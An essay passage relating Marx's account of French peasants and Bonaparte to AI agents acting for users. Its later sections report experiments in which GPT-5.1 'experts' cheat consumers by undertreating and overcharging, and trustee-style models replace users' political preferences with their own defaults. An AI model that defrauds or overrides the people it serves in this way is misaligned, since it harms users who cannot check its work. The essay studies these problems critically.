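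Taxes offer a more ordinary explanation. In March 1848 the new republic had added 45 centimes to every franc of direct tax, which fell heavily on people who owned land. Weber quotes the novelist George Sand, a republican who lived among the peasants of Nohant in central France. She wrote that for them the republic meant taxes and a shortage of money, at a time when their savings were gone and credit was ruinously dear. Cavaignac led the government in December 1848. A peasant who wanted to punish it needed a candidate who could win, and Bonaparte had much the best-known name. (Sand's sympathy had limits. After the elections of 1849 she wrote that the people of Nohant had voted like pigs.)

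A publicity campaign also promoted the name. BU Paris Nanterre describes an army of billposters, leaflet distributors and pedlars of pictures who very quickly linked Bonaparte with his uncle's legend. Bonaparte's friend Victor de Persigny directed the campaign, and his fiancée and a cousin paid for it. So the "historical tradition" in the *18th Brumaire* was partly advertising. The pedlars' success still fits the rest of the argument, because a pedlar can carry the same portrait to a hundred villages without putting any two of them in touch with each other.

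The plebiscite of December 1851 is harder to interpret. The official count was 7.48 million "yes" votes, about 92 per cent of those cast and two million more than Bonaparte had won in 1848. Officials, priests and police pressed people to vote, and the government printed only "yes" ballots. Even so, many specialists take the result as a sign of wide support, according to *Peasants into Citizens* (Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas, 2024), a statistical study of French communes (the smallest administrative units) in these years.

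A peasant could have had decent reasons to vote "yes" even without the pressure. The obvious alternative was the Assembly that had cut the electorate in 1850. Bonaparte had signed that law, but he had now restored the vote. Marx reports that peasants thought the Assembly had held the president back. They may have been wrong, but nobody could have proved it to them, since Bonaparte had never governed without an Assembly to blame. Giving him the benefit of the doubt was a gamble rather than a superstition, though a bad gamble in one respect, because a president who writes his own constitution is difficult to vote out.

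Republicans had their own reasons for denying that the peasants had really chosen. Gaboriaux shows this in the 1860s, when the Empire relaxed its pressure on voters and the countryside kept supporting it. A republican who admitted that these votes were free had to accept either that the regime was legitimate or that the people could be wrong. Many avoided both conclusions by calling the peasant vote free but not political, because it came from people too isolated and too poor to see beyond their own fields. Gaboriaux compares this portrait with the one in the *18th Brumaire* and finds it exaggerated. Some country people moved around, many met state officials in their villages, and they remembered the Revolution. Since the image of the isolated peasant suited the republicans who had lost, there is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

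### Seventy thousand men in arms

The resistance after 2 December 1851 is better evidence. In Paris, some 2,000 people in the eastern districts resisted briefly, and the other cities were quiet. In the countryside, about 70,000 people, most of them peasants, took up arms in some 900 communes and 17 departments. These figures come from Merriman (1983), a review of Ted Margadant's history of the rising. Merriman calls the rising the largest single uprising in nineteenth-century France. It took place mostly in the south and centre. Maurice Agulhon, a historian whom Weber cites, found that the Montagne had established itself in the countryside only south of a line from La Rochelle on the Atlantic to Metz in the north-east.

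Merriman concludes that Marx's comparison of the peasants to a sack of potatoes is "wildly mistaken". He goes too far in adding that Marx overlooked the rural resistance, since Marx raises it as an objection in the chapter. In a country of about 37,000 communes, there was fewer than one insurgent for every hundred "yes" votes in the plebiscite that followed. But voting carried little risk, while insurgents could be shot or transported to Algeria. Degrave and colleagues found the records of 26,884 people whom special tribunals tried afterwards. An uprising on this scale shows that many peasants could act together, though not that most of them opposed Bonaparte.

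How the peasants organised the 1851 rising matters more here than how many took part. Philippe Vigier and Roger Price, two historians of the period, stressed economic hardship. But according to Merriman, Margadant's book shows that the communes that had rioted over taxes and forests in 1848 were not the ones that rose in 1851. The areas that rose had joined wider markets over the previous decades. Their peasants dealt regularly with small towns, and secret societies with rituals and passwords spread from these towns to the villages. When news of the coup arrived, members went to meeting places they had agreed on beforehand. In the departments that stayed quiet, repression had often broken the left already. Peasants there may have failed to rise because the police had destroyed their organisation, rather than because they had never had one.

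Agulhon's main work, on the Var, a department on the Mediterranean coast, shows how little some villages resembled Marx's sack of potatoes. Margadant (1974) reviews it at length in *Peasant Protest in the Second Republic*. Peasants in the Var often lived in large, compact villages alongside artisans and professional men, and many belonged to *chambrées*, private clubs that met in the back rooms of cafés. By the 1840s the district around Toulon averaged 7.2 of these clubs per commune, and the district around Brignoles 5.7. Republicans brought their politics into the clubs. When officials closed them, the members went on meeting in secret, which made them readier to join conspiracies. The places that led the rising in the Var produced wine, olives and cork for export, so families there did not live by what Marx called exchange with nature.

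The Var also does not fit the chapter's claim that the insurgents were protesting "against their own vote" of December 1848. Some of the Var's insurgents must have voted for Bonaparte, but the department was one of only four he lost in that election, according to Wikipedia's *1848 French presidential election*.

The Var was not typical, and not all its insurgents were small-holding peasants. At La Garde-Freinet many were cork-workers from peasant families, who seized several of their employers and made them join the march. Margadant points out that Agulhon studied only a few places in detail, none of them right-wing, so he couldn't check whether conservative villages had just as many clubs. The description in the *18th Brumaire* may fit the peasants of western France much better, since they lived on scattered farms and resisted the influence of the towns.

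Degrave and colleagues come closer to a real test, because they compare villages across the whole country. They use a quirk in a law of 1831, which let the highest taxpayers of each commune elect its council. Every commune with fewer than 300 inhabitants had 30 voters, so the share of inhabitants who could vote fell as population rose, from 12 per cent in a village of 250 to 10 per cent in one of 300. It then stayed at 10 per cent until the population reached 1,000. If voting made villagers more political, the relationship between village size and later political behaviour should also change at 300 inhabitants.

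By this method, wider voting rights in local elections led to more newspapers in 1847, more insurgents in 1851 and more "no" votes in Bonaparte's plebiscites. The effects are modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of men with the vote raised the chance that a village had any insurgents by about one percentage point, and the chances of any newspapers and any "no" votes by about three each. The result for the plebiscites also loses statistical significance when Degrave and colleagues fit curves to the data instead of straight lines. But villages of 270 people presumably farmed much as villages of 330 did. If voting rights made a difference between them, the mode of production can't be the only reason some peasants organised and others didn't.

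In the same data, around four in five of these very small places received at least one newspaper by post in 1847. The subscriber may have been the priest or the landowner, and receiving a newspaper is not the same as having an organisation. Although news was reaching these villages, Degrave and colleagues agree with Marx that most peasants at this time were not politicised.

### Following a neighbour

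Perhaps, as Weber thinks, the peasants who did rise were following local notables, such as lawyers, doctors, mayors and comfortable landowners. In his view, these men brought their friends and dependants into politics, and the peasants marched because they trusted them. In the Aveyron, a republican called Casimir Moins set out for the town of Rodez and raised hardly any peasants until he reached Privezac, where he had friends because he hunted there every year. In the Allier, a secret society had recruited many poor peasants in an area that noble landowners dominated, but that area stayed quiet, and the risings happened where republican notables led them.

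Weber doubts that clubs changed much either. At Puymoisson, in Provence, two of the five clubs (*chambrées*) were "red", but an official inquiry found that their members had adopted the label only to oppose the village administration, which controlled the other three. Some of the insurgents of December 1851 seem not to have known which side they were on. The prefect of the Drôme reported that people in many communes had risen in the name of Louis-Napoleon. One prisoner in the Ardèche said that he had marched for the people's rights, but told his questioner that he had no idea what those were.

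That prisoner is a poor witness, because a man who faced transportation had good reason to say he hadn't understood what he was doing. Much of this evidence comes from prosecutors, prefects and interrogations. Weber also sets a high standard for politics. He considers peasants political when national affairs concern them at least as much as local ones, so someone who marches to lower his taxes doesn't quite qualify. By that standard, the bankers who judged governments by the price of their bonds were not very political either. Weber doesn't look down on such motives, though, and thinks it was perfectly sensible, in the circumstances, to march because a neighbour asked. Peter McPhee, whom Degrave and colleagues quote, instead sees the rising as a desperate attempt to impose radical social change, and he and Weber may both be right about different villages.

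If Weber is even partly right, there is some truth in Marx's claim that the peasants "must be represented". Weber finds no peasants among the leaders of the insurgents who briefly held the town of Digne. But Marx had in mind a representative who ruled the peasants from above, and a country doctor had no such power. He lived nearby, he might treat the poor for nothing, as one medical man in the Puy-de-Dôme did, and his patients could stop listening to him. Peasants without an organisation of their own had found representatives who were not their masters. So the last step of Marx's argument, from needing a representative to having a master, doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and how a representative becomes a master needs a separate explanation.

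Marx's claim that the peasants had only local ties holds up much better. In December 1851 insurgents from around Le Donjon, in the Allier, marched about fifteen miles and captured the government offices at Lapalisse. The townspeople refused to take sides. When the insurgents rang the alarm bell to raise the surrounding country, the peasants who came were mostly unarmed and, by the account Weber follows, mainly curious. The *18th Brumaire*'s phrase "merely a local interconnection" describes their position. The secret societies linked villages to a market town and sometimes to a region, but no body could act for the peasants of France as a whole. This is also the part of the argument that might apply to people who each deal with an AI agent alone. Marx blamed the peasants' lack of wider ties on the small plot, but that can't be the only cause, since peasants in the Var had been meeting in their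 clubs for years before officials closed them.

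## By what standard does a representative diverge from the represented?

Judging how well a country doctor or an emperor represented the peasants requires a standard. Marx thought the peasants needed to move beyond the small plot, with the urban working class as their ally. Most peasants, as far as anyone can tell, wanted to keep their land, pay less tax and cut wood in peace. Bonaparte had already done them a small service in their own terms when he cancelled the forest fines, but by Marx's standard no ruler who helped them keep their plots could serve them at all.

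To say that Bonaparte failed the peasants, then, Marx has to know their interests better than they did. That is possible, since doctors and brokers often know the interests of the people they serve better than those people do. But it requires a standard for judging what the peasants' interests were, and the *18th Brumaire* never states one.

### Three meanings of one word

Balsa finds three senses of "represent" in the book, which help to show where a standard for divergence comes in. He calls the first *terciarización*, roughly "outsourcing". A third party appears in public in place of a group, and the group allows this by voting for him or merely tolerating him. Balsa compares this with Thomas Hobbes's theory of the sovereign, whose subjects agree to treat his acts as their own with no guarantee that he will favour their interests. Bonaparte represented the peasants in this sense once they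 had voted for him. He could not diverge from them in this sense, because it sets no standard that he could fail to meet.

In the second sense, a representative defends a group's interests. Marx says that the industrial bourgeoisie was grateful to the republicans of the *National* for defending protective tariffs. Balsa notes that when such a representative fails, the relationship lasts until the represented perceive the failure, and that a symbol may be enough to keep them content. For example, the peasants were proud of the first Napoleon's army, in which they had defended their new property against foreign enemies. By 1852, as Marx points out, bailiffs and tax collectors were the ones threatening that property, but the peasants were still proud of the army.

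In the third sense, a representative helps to construct the interests he defends. Marx quotes a report in the London *Economist* that France wanted tranquillity above all. Its first piece of evidence was that the president, Bonaparte, had said so. Balsa reads passages like this as showing how Bonaparte and friendly writers taught the bourgeoisie what its interest was. A politician who persuades people that they need tranquillity and then supplies it will seem to serve them well.

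Therborn accuses Marx of exploiting the ambiguity of "represent". Therborn argues that when Marx says the house of Orleans represented finance, he is talking about interests, but when he says Bonaparte represented the peasants, he can only mean that they supported him. Therborn blames the heat of polemic and the novelty of the regime, and thinks these passages started a mistaken tradition of interpretation. In his view, the new state still served the bourgeoisie, and an authoritarian government with peasant votes had simply replaced a parliament of notables.

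Balsa replies that the ambiguity is a strength. In daily life citizens don't separate the three senses. They let a politician stand in for them, assume that he is defending them, and rarely notice how far he has shaped the interest he defends. So leaders who defend only a small part of people's interests can still leave them feeling represented, and a writer who removed the ambiguity might miss this. Balsa admits that Marx may not have been ambiguous on purpose, and he thinks an analyst must still separate the senses to avoid being misled as citizens are.

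This explains why the word works on voters, but it is a weaker defence of Marx's own use. Anyone who says that Bonaparte let the peasants down must be using the second sense, and Marx doesn't say when he switches to it.

Balsa allows an analyst to propose that something is in a class's interest whether or not its members know it, but treats the proposal as a conjecture that only later events can confirm or refute. Later events settled little about the interests of Marx's peasants. Their lives improved under the Empire, but nobody knows how they would have lived under the republic that the insurgents of 1851 were defending. The insurance buyer has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since most households never have the leak that would show which policy was better.

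### Service and support

Therborn distinguishes interests from support, so one can ask separately how well a representative serves the interests of the represented and whether they support him. Marx's cases cover all four combinations, if one accepts his judgements about interests.

| | They support him | They do not support him |
|---|---|---|
| He serves them well | Napoleon I and the peasants, whose new land he secured | The Party of Order and the bourgeoisie in 1851, arguably |
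| He serves them badly | Louis Bonaparte and the peasants in 1851 | The Montagne and the shopkeepers just after 13 June 1849 |

Election returns and newspapers are enough for a fair attempt at the columns. The rows depend on a view of what the represented need, and the entries move when that view changes. If the bourgeoisie needed safe property more than political power, as Marx suggests in his fourth chapter, the Party of Order drops to the bottom row. If a peasant's main interest was access to the forest, there is some case for moving Bonaparte up. The Montagne changed columns instead, because it had regained its voters by March 1850 without having served them any better.

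The provider of an AI agent is like someone who has only the election returns. It can count renewals and good ratings, which measure users' support for the agent. To find out how well the agent serves them, the provider needs a standard and someone competent to apply it.

### Standards for people who cannot judge

Political theorists have tried to make such standards explicit, and they usually start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Pitkin separates authorisation, which concerns how a representative gets the position, from accountability, which concerns whether the represented can punish him for what he does with it. Neither is a standard for how well he does the job, but Pitkin's own definition provides one by requiring him to serve people's interests and stay responsive to their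 wishes. He may use his own judgement, but in a way the represented don't object to, and there should be no serious and lasting conflict between him and them.

People can authorise a representative whose work they don't understand, as they do when they appoint a broker or elect a president. Accountability, however, remains only as a procedure, because they can still dismiss the representative but may do it for a bad reason, as the French businessmen did when they blamed the Assembly for a slump. Acting in people's interest still makes sense as an ideal, but the absence of objections is now weak evidence that a representative has achieved it, since households whose pipes never leaked don't object to the cheap policy.

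Pitkin also distinguishes what people want from what is good for them regardless of what they want. Theorists have not agreed on a measurable account of what is good for people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that political scientists have often used expressed preferences instead. This is sensible for a survey, but it overlooks the peasant or the insurance buyer, who may want the wrong thing because they lack knowledge.

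Russell Hardin, whom the same entry discusses, starts from the premise that most voters are ignorant. He would treat elected officials as professionals whose duties follow from the purpose of their office. This standard works quite well for an insurance agent, since a good one asks about the pipes whether or not the client knows that pipes matter. It helps less with Bonaparte, because the French disagreed about what a president was for.

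In *The Representative Claim*, Michael Saward (2006) objects that Pitkin takes the constituency and its interests as given. On his account, somebody offers a person as standing for a certain picture of the constituency, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. One can describe the campaign of 1848 in these terms. Persigny's pedlars offered Louis Bonaparte as the heir of the emperor who had secured the peasants' land. They pictured a peasantry that still belonged to Napoleon, and left out the peasants' mortgages. Someone who makes such a claim can silence people by speaking in their name, but Saward insists that those people can always dispute it and ask, "who are you to tell me what I want?"

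A peasant could have put the same question to Marx. Saward uses Marx as an example of a claim-maker, because Marx offered the working class as the symbol of a revolutionary future to the people he hoped would join it. Marx's account of the peasants' interests is a claim of the same kind. The peasants had little chance to accept or reject it, because he published it in German in a New York magazine.

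In *Making Representations*, Saward lets constituents judge claims to represent them. A theorist may only examine whether they accept a claim under "reasonable conditions of judgment". This standard works well for the plebiscite of 1851, because a government that prints only "yes" ballots has not provided such conditions. It works badly for the insurance buyer, even if she is under no pressure and has all forty pages of the policy in front of her. If those conditions are reasonable, her acceptance proves little about the policy. If they are unreasonable because she lacks a broker's knowledge, a theorist has to decide how much knowledge is enough, and so takes back part of the judgment that Saward wanted to leave to constituents.

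Some critics call Saward's approach a normative dead end. If representatives help produce people's preferences, it is hard to see why those preferences should bind the representatives. Lisa Disch, another theorist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, answers that citizens can examine how they came to have their preferences, for instance by asking who made the claims and what chance the audience had to respond. A peasant could perhaps have asked who was paying for the portraits. But even if he learned that the campaign was advertising, he might still not know whether Bonaparte's mortgage bank would help him.

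Jane Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, describes representatives whom voters hardly steer at all. She compares them to gyroscopes, because they keep to a direction of their own. Voters choose someone who already wants much the same things as they do, and then leave him alone. They save the effort of watching him, and Mansbridge thinks close watching can make people work less well. She cites an experiment in which the psychologist Edward Deci gave people puzzles in three sessions and paid some of them in the second. In the third, when the experimenter left the room, those people solved fewer puzzles than the ones who had never received any money. (This finding concerns human motivation, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold for software.)

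Mansbridge does not assume that such a representative knows better than the voters, who often look for somebody just like themselves. In an earlier article, *Rethinking Representation*, Mansbridge (2003) accepted that this kind of representative fails the usual tests of democratic accountability, but argued that other tests are more suitable.

Her approach requires less of the represented than Pitkin's or Saward's, because they can judge a person without judging every decision. But it works only if the representative shares their aims and they have good information about his motives, or about a record that reveals them. The peasants had a famous name to go on and almost no record. Users of an AI agent may have a long record, but it consists of earlier jobs whose quality they couldn't judge either.

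### Voting for Maria and Margaret

Designers of AI agents must choose between a delegate, who does what the represented say they want, and a trustee, who does what he judges to be good. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Burke aimed at the good of the whole nation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Andrew Rehfeld points out that the distinction between delegate and trustee mixes up whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement he relies on, and how far he responds to sanctions. An AI trustee could rely entirely on its own judgement, as Burke did, but aim at the good of a single user.

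Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models vote both as delegates and as trustees. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku then voted on these people's behalf. All four models were well behind the best ones by late 2026.

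The results cover ten proposals on which experts have no settled view, such as raising the minimum wage, regulating abortion more strictly and increasing immigration. Another five concern subjects on which the researchers found a stable expert consensus: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination for schoolchildren. Every proposal had a counterpart with the opposite meaning, so a model could not do well by always voting yes.

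As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it rated from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the proposal passed and if it failed. Depending on the prompt, it gave each outcome separate scores for the short and long term or for each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined each outcome's scores, varying the weight on the future, and took the outcome with the higher total as the vote. They also asked each model, without any biography, whether the policy would benefit society, and treated the answer as the model's default position.

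One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare, reasoning that she believed in limited government. As her trustee, it scored "yes" at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. If *w* is the weight on the short term, the total score is 55*w* + 70(1 − *w*) for "yes" and 75*w* + 50(1 − *w*) for "no". With *w* at 0.7, "no" wins by 67.5 to 59.5. With *w* at 0.3, "yes" wins by 65.5 to 57.5. The two are equal when *w* is 0.5.

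On the contested proposals, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted with the model's default more often than delegates did.

| Share of votes on contested proposals that matched the model's default | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
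| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The defaults tended to be liberal. Averaged over the four models, delegates supported more immigration for 59 per cent of the profiles, and long-term trustees for 92 per cent. The proposal's wording doesn't explain the increase, because opposition to reducing immigration also rose, from about 70 to 88 per cent. One exception was Claude Sonnet, which opposed a higher minimum wage by default and moved further from that position as a trustee.

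On the subjects with an expert consensus, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Across all five subjects, agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent for Republican profiles and from 79 to 88 per cent for people on low incomes. Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because trustees bring people closer to well-founded expert opinion but also introduce the model's bias where there is no expert answer.

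The evidence of bias is stronger than the evidence of benefit. On the consensus subjects, the models' defaults nearly always agreed with the experts, so a trustee that drifted towards its default would have produced the same improvement as one that reasoned well about people's interests. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test whether the trustee corrects or follows its default on questions where the default is wrong.

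Some of the scores were also plainly unreliable. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs in 97 per cent of cases and to keep them low in every case. It also voted both to ban genetically modified food and to allow it. The researchers suspect that this model was too weak for the task. But a stronger model is not obviously a more neutral trustee, since on contested proposals the gap between delegate and trustee was about twice as wide for GPT-4o as for GPT-4o mini.

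"Bias" may be too harsh a word for part of the shift. Another imaginary voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As delegate, GPT-4o had her vote against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believed in self-reliance. As trustee, it scored having the pension at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and not having it at 50 and 40. Margaret probably would be better off with the pension, so a trustee that votes for it may be judging her interests correctly.

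The trustee may be wrong about her vote. One of the prompts told the model to think of a person's benefit as money, relationships, happiness and career. Margaret's conviction that people should provide for their own old age doesn't fit easily under any of these, and she may also vote for what she thinks is good for the country. The gap between Democratic and Republican profiles was 73 percentage points in the delegates' votes and 24 in the long-term trustees' votes. So the trustees treated most of the disagreement between the parties as if it came from people misjudging what would benefit them. Margaret doesn't exist, so no one can ask her whether she agrees, and Fulay and colleagues list this among the study's main limitations.

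### The designer in Marx's position

A designer who wants an agent to serve its users' real interests has to decide what counts as a benefit and how much the distant future matters. In Maria's case, how much weight the future gets is enough to decide the vote, and nothing in her biography determines that weight. Marx made both decisions for the peasants. He gave great weight to their debts and hardly any to their pride in owning land, and he looked far enough ahead to regard the small plot as already lost.

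The designer therefore faces an old objection to Marx, that nothing the represented say can count against his account of their interests. Marx can say that peasants who agree with him have understood their interests and that those who vote for Bonaparte have not understood them yet. Similarly, the designer can take Margaret's approval of her trustee's vote as confirmation and attribute any protest to short-term thinking.

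In some ways the designer's position is worse than Marx's. Marx could not cast anyone's vote, but an agent may buy the policy or send the form before the user has heard its reasons. The same model may also act for millions of people, with the same bias each time. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move towards trustees could give providers a great deal of power, and say that an agent acting as a trustee should do so openly.

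Choosing a delegate instead doesn't solve the problem. A faithful delegate will get the £300 policy for a household that asks for something cheap, and a model that goes along with whatever its users already believe can please them while harming them. Saward also points out that a delegate, like a trustee, needs to know the constituents' interests, and that one can interpret a constituency in several ways. The delegates in the experiment had only a biography to work from, and they seem to have relied heavily on the voter's party.

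The objection to Marx is much weaker when the represented have chosen the goal and the representative only knows more about how to reach it. In his case against the mortgage bank, the peasants wanted to keep their land and Marx argued that the bank would help them lose it, so a peasant who believed him would have had his own reason to oppose the bank. But when Marx says that their interest lies beyond the small plot, he replaces their goal with his. An agent that buys the £340 policy is like Marx opposing the bank, because the household already wants protection from a bill it can't pay and just doesn't know that slow leaks can cause one. An agent that votes for more immigration on behalf of someone who opposes it is probably closer to replacing that person's goal with its own.

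Many decisions involve both goals and means, including some that the researchers classed as matters of expert consensus. Dentists can establish that fluoride prevents tooth decay, but they have no special knowledge of whether a town should be allowed to add it to the water of people who object.

A deliberative poll is one way to find out what people would want if they knew more, without leaving the answer to a theorist. James Fishkin introduced the method, in which a random sample of citizens answers some questions, learns about the subject, discusses it in small groups and answers again. A provider could poll a few hundred households in this way about two insurance policies. If nearly all of them switched to the more expensive one once they understood slow leaks, the agent's choice would rest on the judgement of people like the user as well as the designer's.

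Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that such polls show what a better-informed public would think, not what the public does think, and that the organisers choose the options. They also doubt that a public has a single, already existing will to measure. They argue that people should treat an AI system's picture of that will as a compass and never as a binding decision. If the same rule applied to individuals, Margaret's trustee would show her its scores and leave the vote to her. That seems right for a vote on pensions, but it would be little use for the hundreds of small decisions that people give to an agent because they don't want to make them.

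## Do AI agents diverge from their users, and do the users notice?

People seldom review the small decisions they delegate to an agent. For half a century, economists have studied customers who must take an expert's word, mostly customers of doctors and car mechanics. Darby and Karni (1973) coined the term "credence goods" for what such experts sell, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*.

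Darby and Karni argued that sellers tend to prescribe too much, even when they compete, under two conditions, which Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what he needs, and it is cheaper for one person to diagnose the problem and fix it, so whoever finds the fault also sells the repair. An insurance-buying agent also combines the two jobs, since it decides what cover a household needs and then buys it.

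Some of the best evidence comes from comparing customers who know more with customers who know less. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Chiu and Karni mention an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. Doctors may have their own reasons to avoid surgery, but a passenger who doesn't know the way has no reason to want a detour.

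### Three ways to buy the wrong policy

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three things that can go wrong. In undertreatment, a customer needs an expensive service but gets a cheap one that doesn't solve his problem. In overtreatment, he needs the cheap service but gets the expensive one, and the extra benefit is worth less than the extra cost. In overcharging, he needs and gets the cheap service but pays for the expensive one.

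An agent that buys home insurance could do all three. One policy costs £300 and excludes slow leaks, and another costs £340 and covers them. For a house with an old pipe and the same risk as before, the extra cover is worth £60 a year. For the house next door, which has new pipes and a tenth of the risk, it is worth £6.

If the agent buys the £300 policy for the house with the old pipe, that is undertreatment, and the household loses £20 a year on average (60 − 40). If it buys the £340 policy for the house with new pipes, that is overtreatment, and the loss is £34 (40 − 6). If it buys the £300 policy for the house with new pipes but takes £340 from the owner's account, it has overcharged him by £40. Until there is a leak, all three look the same to the owners. A copy of the policy would expose the overcharging but not the other two, because the owners don't know how likely their pipes are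 to leak.

The agent's incentives depend on how its provider earns money. With a commission of 10 per cent, the provider makes £34 on one policy and £30 on the other, so it earns more if every house gets the more expensive one. If it earned £30 on both, it would have no reason to prefer either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can push experts towards prices that earn them the same on each service, so that they lose no money by being honest, but only under certain conditions. Customers must be alike and must stay with the expert who diagnoses them. They must also be able to check which service they received (verifiability), or the law must make the expert solve the problem (liability). Chiu and Karni let customers differ in how much a second opinion costs them and how long they can wait, and they find no equilibrium without fraud.

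### Language models as experts and customers

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides of such a market, with four experts and four consumers in each. A consumer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and a solution was worth $10. The cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost $6 and solved both kinds. The experts posted a price for each treatment, and each consumer either picked an expert or stayed out and took $1.60.

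Economic theory predicts that if players are selfish and there are no rules, an expert will always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, *p*. This treatment solves the problem half the time, so the consumer makes 5 − *p* dollars on average, which beats $1.60 only if *p* is $3 or less (prices are whole dollars). At $3, the consumer makes $2 on average and the expert makes $1. If consumers can verify the treatment, competition should drive the two prices to $3 and $7. The expert then makes $1 on either treatment and has no reason to cheat, and the consumer makes $5 on average. Verifiability should double the market's total earnings from $12 to $24 a round.

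GPT-5.1 played differently. In one-round markets with no rules, experts without a stated objective set average prices of $5 and $8. They always planned to give the cheap treatment at the higher price, and no consumers came. A liability rule brought in all the consumers, but the experts still overcharged them.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers entered the market, but the cheating continued. Erlei and Meub compare their results with those in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), where people played almost the same game. In the table, "reputation" means that a consumer could recognise an expert it had used before.

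| Rate of undertreatment | No rules | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | under 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

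Human experts cheated a great deal, but each rule reduced the cheating. The rules made little difference to GPT-5.1, whose behaviour depended mostly on one sentence in its instructions. Among humans, verifiability raised the market's efficiency, roughly the share of the possible gains that the players achieved, from 13 to 34 per cent. With GPT-5.1 experts that had no stated objective, it lowered efficiency from 47 to 9 per cent.

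The consumers contributed to the problem by entering when prices looked low and ignoring which treatment was more profitable for the expert. In the markets with selfish experts and reputation but no verifiability, the four consumers earned a total of $55 over 16 rounds, but would have earned $102 by staying out. They kept entering even though each had a record of its own payoffs.

The experts in this experiment had no users, so it doesn't show that AI agents cheat their own users. Their instructions told them to find a strategy for playing the game themselves and, except under liability, said they had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. All the players were also instances of one model. The consumer side is closer to real use, because there GPT-5.1 was doing roughly what a shopping agent does, and an agent that shops by price would buy the £300 policy for every house in the street.

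The experiment also suggests a way to tell divergence from error. An agent can fail its user because it lacks the skill or because something other than the user's interest steers it, and only the second is divergence. The Montagne's march in June 1849 was mostly an error, since the deputies wanted what the shopkeepers wanted but misjudged how to get it. When Erlei and Meub kept the same model but changed a sentence about its aim to tell it to be fair, undertreatment in the markets without rules fell from 100 per cent to 2. The model could treat consumers properly, so lack of skill didn't cause the earlier undertreatment.

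### A strong negotiator and a weak one

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) acted for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025 Claude, the company's model, interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and each had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and nobody could step in.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to a real exchange of goods and money, and participants didn't learn which one until they had filled in a survey.

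People whose agent was Opus closed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

The participants hardly noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both parties. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus had made, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

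Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That is quite likely, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than it looks. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with no overall preference and also with three-quarters of people preferring Opus. The fairness question was about whether a deal favoured one party, and $38 for a broken bike may be fair even though a better negotiator would have got $65. Someone who preferred the Haiku run may also just have liked the things it bought. Even in the run that counted, where every agent was Opus, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The participants were also Anthropic employees who had volunteered to let Claude trade for them, so they probably started out well disposed to it.

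Haiku got its clients worse prices than Opus did because it was less skilled. It had the same instructions as Opus and wasn't working for anyone else, so this is error rather than divergence. But the seller of the bike couldn't have known that from the $38 sale price, because an agent colluding with the buyer might have got the same amount.

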